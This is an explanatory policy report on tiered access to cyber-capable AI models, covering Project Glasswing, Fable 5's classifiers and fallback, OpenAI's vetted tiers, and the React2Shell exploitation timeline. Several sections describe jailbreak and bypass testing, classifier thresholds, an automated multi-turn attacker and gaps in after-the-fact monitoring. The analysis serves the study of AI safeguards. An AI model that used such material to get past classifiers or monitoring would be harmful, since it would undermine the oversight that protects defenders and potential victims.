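# Why tiered access to AI models struggles to separate cyber defenders from attackers

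## How tiered access to cyber capability works

Under tiered access, an AI company offers different users different versions of a model, depending on how far it trusts them. In cybersecurity, anyone can use the public tier, which has full guardrails, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Only approved users can use the restricted tier, which has some of those guardrails turned off. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes. The main cases of 2026 are Claude Mythos Preview and the closed list of Project Glasswing; Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart to Mythos 5; and OpenAI's Daybreak, with its vetting of users.

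Tiered access is meant to give defenders a strong tool without giving it to attackers. This is hard because the two groups do much of the same work.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break in or cause damage. The definitions collected by NIST, the US standards agency, include weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability, and Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it as a tool that misuses one to attack a system. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines on which someone installs it. In a penetration test, a security team attacks a system to find its weak points. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, defines such a test as "an authorized simulated cyberattack". The word "authorized" matters most because the testers do what intruders do. Incident response means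 finding out how intruders broke in, removing what they left behind and getting the system running again.

### One flaw, from report to repair

On 29 November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React Server Components, part of a free toolkit for building websites. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, put the software's reach at 50 million websites and products. The flaw was in how the software decoded incoming data. An attacker could run commands on a server by sending it one specially built web request, without a password. The flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10 out of 10. Until Davidson reported it, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker.

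According to the timeline in React (2025), security staff at Meta confirmed the flaw on 30 November, and a fix existed the next day. The React team then tested the fix with hosting companies and other open-source projects, and released the patch and announced the flaw on 3 December.

Attackers could also use the announcement to find the flaw. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted break-ins within hours, and Moses, Amazon's security chief, linked early attempts to Chinese state-backed groups. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dated the first genuine public exploit to about 30 hours after disclosure, and released his own several hours later. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a ready-made version was available on 5 December for Metasploit, a toolkit that penetration testers use. That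 morning, the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of those under active attack.

In those first days it would have been hard to tell the two sides apart by what they did. Both read the advisory, worked out what the patch had changed, wrote or fetched an exploit, and searched the internet for servers that still had the flaw. Davidson and a collaborator also built scanners and reconnaissance tools, to warn the people affected. The hostile groups that Cloudflare tracked used standard vulnerability scanners and a well-known platform for testing web applications. Cloudflare's filters recorded 582 million hits on their React2Shell rules between 3 and 11 December. Scanning programs usually send a label with each request, and four of the ten most common labels in this traffic named a security firm or a company's in-house security team. Some of those labels were surely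 real, but senders write their own labels and can copy someone else's.

Defenders also had good reason to try to break the patches. On 11 December, React (2025) announced that researchers doing this had found two more flaws. These were less severe because neither let an outsider run code, but everyone who had already updated had to update again.

The work of attackers and defenders diverges once somebody is inside a server that is not theirs. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes hour by hour what happened to one such server. On the afternoon of 5 December, an intruder installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, others added several back doors, and more than 100 internet addresses sent suspicious requests. Then someone replaced the site's front page with a warning, in four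 languages, that the owner should patch React2Shell at once. The advice was sound but incomplete, and the person who left it had no right to be on the server. Because a patch fixes the vulnerability without removing back doors, JPCERT/CC tells owners to look for signs of a break-in as well.

AI has since sped up the shared steps for everybody. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) credits Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber with finding a comparable flaw in the website software WordPress. The firm used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the work, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*. WordPress's makers patched the flaw on 17 July 2026, and public exploits appeared within hours. Tenable (2026) reports that observers attribute this speed to AI tools, which make it easier for either side to compare old code with new and build an exploit from the difference. Searchlight Cyber found that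 active attacks began less than two days after the patch, and described other responders as running the same race as the attackers.

Defenders can't count on being the only ones to find a flaw. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a language used by much of the web, on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and the firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The public patch came on 21 October. Moses reported that Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, from an address belonging to an anonymising service. It is unclear who made the attempt.

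### Why a request seldom shows its purpose

This kind of security work is dual use because the same knowledge serves defence and attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with the React2Shell vulnerability. In its sample prompt, a user links to React's advisory and requests a working exploit and a short document to go with it. For the general public, GPT-5.5 either flags the chat as a possible security risk or declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks version numbers. For a user OpenAI has approved, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on.

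A website owner checking that a patch had worked might send the same prompt, word for word, as an attacker trying to break into the site.

A defender's request differs from an attacker's in who is asking, whose system it targets, and whether the owner agreed. The AI companies draw roughly the same line. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate exploit development and penetration testing from the harmful kind: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" OpenAI wants more confidence about the user, the systems they are targeting and the authorisation for the work.

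A user can type a job title, claim to own a server or paste in a letter of permission, but a model with access only to the conversation can't verify any of these. An honest penetration tester and an attacker who lies well may well give the same context.

Some requests reveal more about a user's intent than others, and Anthropic sorts them into four groups for Fable 5. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as those for evading security software. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, exploit development and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can already find. Searching code for flaws can therefore fall into either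 dual-use group, depending on how hard the flaw is to find and how good other available tools are. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

### The layers of guardrails

Companies stack several kinds of guardrail, and each has different information to work with.

A trained refusal is a model's learned habit of declining certain requests. It depends on what is in the conversation, including the request, any files the user attached and whatever the user claims about the job. This is enough to recognise a request for ransomware, but it helps much less with a request for a penetration test, where the right response depends on whether the user's claims are true. The user also writes most of this material, which makes room for a bypass, or jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails.

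In addition to the model's own refusals, a safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller AI system, checks requests and answers and can block them. Because it is separate, it may stop a prompt that gets past the main model, and it can recognise a working exploit in an answer however innocent the question was. But it judges only text, so it may correctly detect an exploit for the React2Shell vulnerability and have no way to know whether the server's owner requested it.

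Monitoring after the fact covers more behaviour than checking each message separately. An account that probes the servers of a hundred unrelated companies does not look much like a tester with one client, though each message might pass on its own. But the delay gives attackers time to act. Attacks exploiting the React2Shell vulnerability began within hours of its disclosure, so a review the next morning could get an attacker's account closed but be too late to protect the first servers.

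Account controls apply to the user rather than the text. The provider vets users, checking who they are and what work they do before lifting guardrails, and then protects their accounts, because a login that gives access to restricted capabilities is worth stealing. OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June 2026. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing, the theft of logins through fake messages and pages.

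Only account controls give the company independent evidence about who is asking. It mostly has to take the user's word about the target and whether its owner has consented. In a second sample prompt in OpenAI's announcement, for example, a user asks the model to try the React2Shell exploit on a live server identified only by a made-up web address. GPT-5.5 declines, even for an approved user, and offers a check limited to systems the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for a smaller and more closely vetted group, builds the tool for attacking the live server and tests it on a local copy. Nothing in the prompt indicates who owns the address, so OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

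### Three ways to build tiers

One option is a closed list, where the company gives the model only to partners it picks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* groups Glasswing with other schemes in which chosen researchers use a company's most advanced model to find flaws. A short list makes careful vetting practical but leaves out nearly every defender in the world.

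A company can also keep one model and vary the guardrails by account. The programme in OpenAI's first example, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, works this way. Approved users get the same model as everyone else, but its classifiers refuse fewer of their requests. The classifiers still block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The company can add a defender by checking them and changing their account settings, so this approach can reach far more people than a closed list can.

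Loosening the classifiers does not change the model's trained refusals, however, so a user with permission to attack a client's network may still be refused. The remaining option is to train a separate version that refuses less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained it primarily "to be more permissive on security-related tasks". It did not intend the first preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, or expect it to do better on every cyber test.

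When people call a restricted model "more capable", they therefore often mean that it refuses fewer requests. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber did slightly outperform the standard model in June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities, while the standard model scored 81.8%. By that measure, anyone who can get the standard model to comply already has most of the restricted model's capability.

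The benefit of bypassing a public model's guardrails depends on whether the restricted tier uses the same underlying model. If it does, the public version already has the same cyber skill, and an attacker who gets past its guardrails doesn't need to steal a restricted account. If the restricted tier uses a stronger model, the bypass gives the attacker only the public model's skill, and they have to get onto the list of approved users to get more.

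### Two kinds of error

Any tier can admit attackers and exclude defenders. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for the React2Shell exploit in the same words, and that 990 of them are defenders. A classifier that uses only the text of the request must either help all 1,000 or block the 990 defenders along with the ten attackers. Better classifiers can distinguish kinds of requests more accurately, but they can't separate attackers from defenders who send identical text.

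Companies can choose whether to err more often by blocking harmless requests or by allowing harmful ones. Anthropic uses a safety margin, which means its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin produces more false positives. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and it accepts that the classifiers will block a large fraction of low-risk work. It also expects to block high-risk dual use until it can better limit access to "known good actors". High-risk dual use includes work for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Davidson reported React2Shell through Meta's bug bounty.

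Vetting users before granting access leads to the same two errors, admitting some attackers and excluding some defenders. An attacker may have a registered company and a convincing website, while an honest researcher who works alone may have neither. A slow approval can do as much harm as a refusal when a public exploit appears in 30 hours.

A company can also count the defenders it wrongly refuses more easily than the attackers it wrongly helps. Refused defenders can complain, but attackers who get help have every reason to keep quiet, and their victims may not notice for some time. The owner of the Japanese server learned of the break-in on the evening of 7 December, more than two days after the first malware went in, because a website user reported the defaced page.

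## Claude Mythos Preview and the closed list of Project Glasswing

The strictest access scheme of 2026 had no public tier. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking, and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it, and only for defensive work.

Anthropic set out its reasons in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It judged that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in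 a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also chained together several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

The makers of these three programs had already released patches, but more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on 7 April, as members of Congress pointed out in a letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Anyone else with the model could have searched for the same flaws.

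Anthropic also had no guardrails that it trusted with this model. It wanted better ways to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before any wide release, and planned to try new ones on a less risky Opus model first. Until then, it relied on vetting alone to keep attackers out. The list would at least give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

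### Who got onto the list

Anthropic later put the first group given access at "roughly 50" organisations, more than the 40 or so that Axios reported. It named 11 outside partners, all American: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

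Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 participants if shared evenly. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and let maintainers of open-source software apply for access through a separate programme.

On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200. Fewer were probably using the model in early June, because each new organisation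 first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Choosing Glasswing partners by their reach means a short list can protect many people. If Google or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This approach does much less for a hospital that runs its own old software or takes months to install a patch.

### What the partners found

The best-known result came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

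CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* lists Mozilla's severity ratings as 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low, which add up to the count of 271. Mozilla said it hadn't seen "any bugs that couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, but no human team could have found so many so quickly.

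The two rounds, with counts of 22 and 271, were not a controlled comparison, and the Firefox team had been hunting for bugs around the clock since February, so the difference doesn't show that the new model is twelve times better. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models" for the clean-up as a whole.

The totals for the whole programme are just as hard to interpret. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counted published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found that those rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a huge search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on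 the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited open-source code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large codebase.

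Epoch AI is much more confident about exploits, which Mythos Preview writes far better than earlier models did. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so people have fewer false alarms to check. But attackers need exploits, while defenders can often fix a flaw without writing one. If Epoch AI is right, the closed list mostly held back a skill that attackers need. Defenders who weren't on the list also lost less than the Firefox numbers suggest, because they could already search for flaws with public models.

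Anthropic wrote in June that the slowest part of the job was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. Many partners had also started using the model to write patches.

### The unauthorised access of April 2026

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's source asked not to be named, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

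An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had no indication that the activity had spread further. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings.

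There is no public evidence that the group harmed anyone, and the members of Congress noted that the model was not stolen. But only one unnamed person has vouched for how the group used it. The live demonstration suggests that the outsiders still had access when Bloomberg was preparing its story. If so, they had used the model for up to two weeks without anyone shutting them out, even though Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. Their requests may not have raised any alarms because they avoided hacking, although that could have looked odd in a programme meant for security work.

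A list of 50 organisations also covers far more than 50 people. Members have employees and contractors, and Anthropic has suppliers. Any one of them could let an outsider in by being careless, and checking the members more thoroughly would not have helped if the weak point was a supplier.

### How soon a public model caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic published its documentation for Mythos Preview, according to R&D World. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at hacking.

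AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on practice tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded at 52.4%. A few weeks earlier, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had given Mythos Preview a score of 73%, so a difference of two or three points doesn't mean much.

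The other main test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Ten runs is a very small sample, so the 95% Wilson intervals for the true success rates are wide, at 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5 and 11% to 60% for Mythos Preview. The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the models could set off alarms without penalty.

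Axios took the results to mean that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the extra caution, or that critics were right to suspect that a shortage of computing power was behind the slow release.

However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the partners had a stronger one, according to Epoch AI. In May, AISI published results for a newer version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 now completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs.

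Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but going by the central estimates, the partners were ahead of the public by about four months of normal progress.

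A public model matched the early version of Mythos Preview after about two weeks, but it had not matched the version given to organisations on the closed list. GPT-5.5's public version also had strict guardrails, although AISI found a way past them. The closed list therefore still served some purpose after the end of April, but the lead it protected was shorter than the six to 18 months Anthropic had predicted. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

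### Who should choose the defenders

Project Glasswing let a private company decide which defenders got the best tool first. The Stimson Center, a Washington policy institute, objects to this in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that limiting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and makes everyone else dependent on their decisions. It also argues that restrictions can only work for a short time, since other models will soon catch up, and that they divert money and attention from better patching and stronger infrastructure. The institute concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of this kind, but it worries that the arrangement will become normal and that a less well-meaning company could use it to control who gets access to AI.

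The way the list grew gives some support to this objection. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't check whether it chose well. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access in April. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so a list of 200 leaves out nearly all of them.

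The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access, on national security grounds. Anthropic widened it in June, after several weeks of working with the government, its partners and the security industry. If anything, the White House's involvement made matters worse for a hospital that wanted to be on the list, because its admission now depended on private discussions between a company and the White House.

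The main argument for a short list is that it is the easiest to monitor. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (CAL-CSIC), describes Glasswing as managing the risk of misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls. Anthropic can learn how 50 organisations normally use the model and contact them when that use changes, but it couldn't do this for 100,000. Since defensive work looks so much like an attack, the company has to know who its users are and what they are working on.

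The April incident weakens this argument. Outsiders reportedly got in on the first day, when the list was at its shortest, through one of the vendor environments that California counted among the protections. Still, a longer list would not necessarily have been safer, because more members would have meant more logins and suppliers to track.

A list can also stay short without a company writing the rules alone. The more than 30 members of Congress from both parties who signed the May letter asked the White House's national cyber director to set up a voluntary framework for giving vetted defenders early access, with "clear, consistent criteria" for expanding, limiting or delaying it. They did not want Anthropic to open the model to everyone. They wanted the framework to cover who is eligible, how companies vet them, how to secure suppliers' systems and how to withdraw access after misuse. Anthropic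 had suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be best placed to do this sort of work in the medium term.

Anthropic moved away from the closed list on 6 October 2026, but it still decides who gets access. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, which security teams can apply for based on their work, and announced that Glasswing's members would move into one of them, Specialized Access.

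## Claude Fable 5, the public model in front of Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which only the partners in Project Glasswing could use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The public model therefore had all the hacking skill of the restricted one, and Anthropic relied on guardrails to stop the public from using that skill.

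On 2 June, when it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" strong enough safeguards, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough for a general release. The most likely explanation is that it gave up on precision. It tuned the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and it conceded that they were stricter than ideal. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

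Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model, on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. When Fable 5's guardrails work, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so an attacker who gets past them gains roughly the difference in capability between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

### What happens to a request

In comments to Reuters quoted by teiss, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave the example of a college student asking Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities in a piece of software.

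Safety classifiers check more of the request than the student's last message. The German security blogger van de Meer (2026) writes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that on Opus 5.5, a later model with similar guardrails, the classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results. An old exploit in an attached folder can therefore set them off even if the user doesn't ask about it.

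If the classifiers find nothing in the request or the answer, the student gets what Mythos 5 would have written.

In Penn's example, they do find something, so Fable 5 doesn't answer and the request falls back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber guardrails, so the student may still not get a full answer. The student does get a notice about the switch. The one van de Meer received on Opus 5.5 included the replacement model's name, the label "cyber" and an offer to edit the request and try again. This helps an honest user who phrased something badly, but it also gives an attacker immediate feedback. The Decoder reports that developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a plain block by default.

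Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when a business customer uses them through another company's cloud. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. The records help Anthropic spot attacks spread across many requests and find harmless requests that it blocked by mistake.

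With the fallback, a user whose harmless request sets off a classifier gets a weaker answer instead of none. This makes mistakes less harmful, so Anthropic can block more requests. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the design on these grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that the realistic alternative was Opus for everyone, not Mythos 5 for everyone, so falling back 5% of the time is better than using Opus 100% of the time.

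That is a good argument for someone who mostly writes ordinary software, but a much weaker one for a penetration tester. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus 4.8 handles those tasks.

### Four kinds of request

The table adds two examples for each of Anthropic's four categories of cyber request. They come from a longer list that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned from its recall in July.

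| Category | Two examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing a program that wipes a victim's data; hijacking the routes that internet traffic takes | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs on it; testing the security of industrial control systems | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
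| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Taking malware apart to see how it works; translating code into a more secure language | Allow it, and treat any block as a probable mistake |

Anthropic blocks Fable 5 users from both of the first two categories, but the distinction between them matters for vetting. Anthropic can imagine lifting the block on high-risk dual use for people who do that work as a normal part of their job. It is much more reluctant to lift the block on prohibited work.

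The classifiers also don't always treat benign work as Anthropic intends. Anthropic lists malware analysis and incident response as benign, but by October its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) was warning users of its public models that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and suggesting that professionals apply for vetted access.

Anthropic wanted to block only the search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. If many models can already find a flaw, Fable 5 gives an attacker little extra help, but it may help the software's owner fix the flaw sooner. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find would give an attacker a zero-day that defenders have no good way to look for. Because attackers can build an exploit from a description of a flaw, Anthropic also blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically.

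Under this rule, Fable 5 could point out a common programming mistake that any decent scanner would catch, but it probably should not have found the OpenBSD flaw that people had missed for 27 years.

The rule is hard to apply. The student's request reads the same whether the software contains an easy flaw, a very hard one or none at all, and nobody knows which until the model has examined the software. A classifier could check the model's answer instead, but then it has to judge how hard the flaw was to find, and flaws often look obvious once someone has pointed them out. The right threshold also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

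The rule also hurts defenders. It withholds the flaws they most need a strong model to find, since they can find the easy ones with the tools they have.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and Anthropic picks the score at which blocking starts. To create a safety margin, Anthropic sets that score lower than it would need to be if the classifier never made mistakes, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

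The margin also gives some protection against bypasses. Someone who partly tricks the classifier may only get answers to requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. They would have to trick it much more thoroughly to get exploit chains or ransomware. Anthropic judged that the bypass behind the June recall had only reached the margin.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Suppose also that a very good classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

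| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 49,950 | 50,940 |
| Let through | 10 | 949,050 | 949,060 |

Only 990 of the 50,940 flagged requests, about 2%, are malicious. The rest are false positives, although the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in 20. Harmless requests are so much more common that even this small share of them far outnumbers the malicious requests the classifier catches.

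Now suppose Anthropic widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It stops nine more malicious requests and blocks 49,950 more harmless ones, or 5,550 for each additional malicious request stopped. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm those nine requests would have led to. Many people would accept the trade if one of them would have led to a hospital being shut down, but it looks like a bad trade if all nine came from teenagers who couldn't have used the answers.

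If a better classifier caught the same 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones, about one in six blocked requests would be malicious.

No threshold can separate an attacker from a defender who sends identical text, because both requests get the same score. Blocking at random doesn't help either, because it stops the same share of defenders as attackers.

Suppose that, in the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 malicious requests are word-for-word copies of requests from defenders, and that 20 defenders send each of them. To catch 990 malicious requests, the classifier has to catch at least 390 of these 400, so it also blocks at least 7,800 identical requests from defenders. More training can't remove these false positives. Anthropic can avoid them only by catching fewer malicious requests or by using information from outside the text, such as who owns the account.

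### What the launch tests measured

The best-known test result Anthropic released with Fable 5 is that the guardrails triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes fallbacks that rightly stopped something harmful. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions the guardrails disrupted by mistake.

The 5% figure is an average over all users, though, and most people never ask about hacking, so the rate for defenders can be higher. If 4% of sessions involved security work (another invented figure), the classifiers could interrupt all of them and the total would still be under 5%. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took the 5% for a false-positive rate and was surprised that legitimate security prompts triggered the guardrails much more often.

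The 5% of sessions is also not comparable with the 5% of harmless requests in the example above, because a session can contain many requests and counts if even one is flagged. If each session had ten requests, a classifier that flagged one request in 200 would disrupt about 5% of sessions. Fable 5's classifiers therefore probably flag harmless requests far less often than the imaginary classifier does.

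To test the safeguards against attackers, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for bypasses. In over 1,000 hours, they found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks. This is good evidence that such a bypass is hard to find. But if testers find universal bypasses at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of about one every 330 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. A criminal group that expected to make millions from the model could easily spend longer than that. The result also doesn't cover narrower bypasses, which may be all that an attacker with one particular target needs.

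Anthropic wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief test. It didn't claim that such bypasses were impossible, but aimed to make any remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them on a large scale. Anthropic would use the 30-day records to catch them, which makes those records more important than they may seem.

In a third test, an unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading security software. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques, so a criminal who copies a technique from a web forum will probably fail. The partner found Fable 5's guardrails more robust than those of any other model it tested.

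However, each of these requests was a single message with no follow-up, while real attackers can reply, rephrase and split a job into pieces. Developers can also prepare for published techniques in ways they can't for unpublished ones. And the partner used requests it considered harmful, so the test didn't cover requests that look the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker.

Anthropic's own tests filled some of these gaps. In one, it set Fable 5 to block requests instead of falling back, and gave it hacking tasks. The classifiers kept it from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them. In another, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and could rewind or start again whenever the guardrails blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, such as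 encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful bypass on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the automated attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber guardrails was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which seems fair on this evidence. The tests showed much less about the effect on defenders, since none of these headline results measured how much legitimate security work the guardrails blocked.

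### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Penn told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to send fewer harmless requests to Opus 4.8 over time. At first it sent more, because the classifier it added to end the recall flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

On 21 August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, for customers on its Enterprise plans. This gave them some of the restricted model's skill without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it. Claude Security customers choose the code to scan and get back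 a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit.

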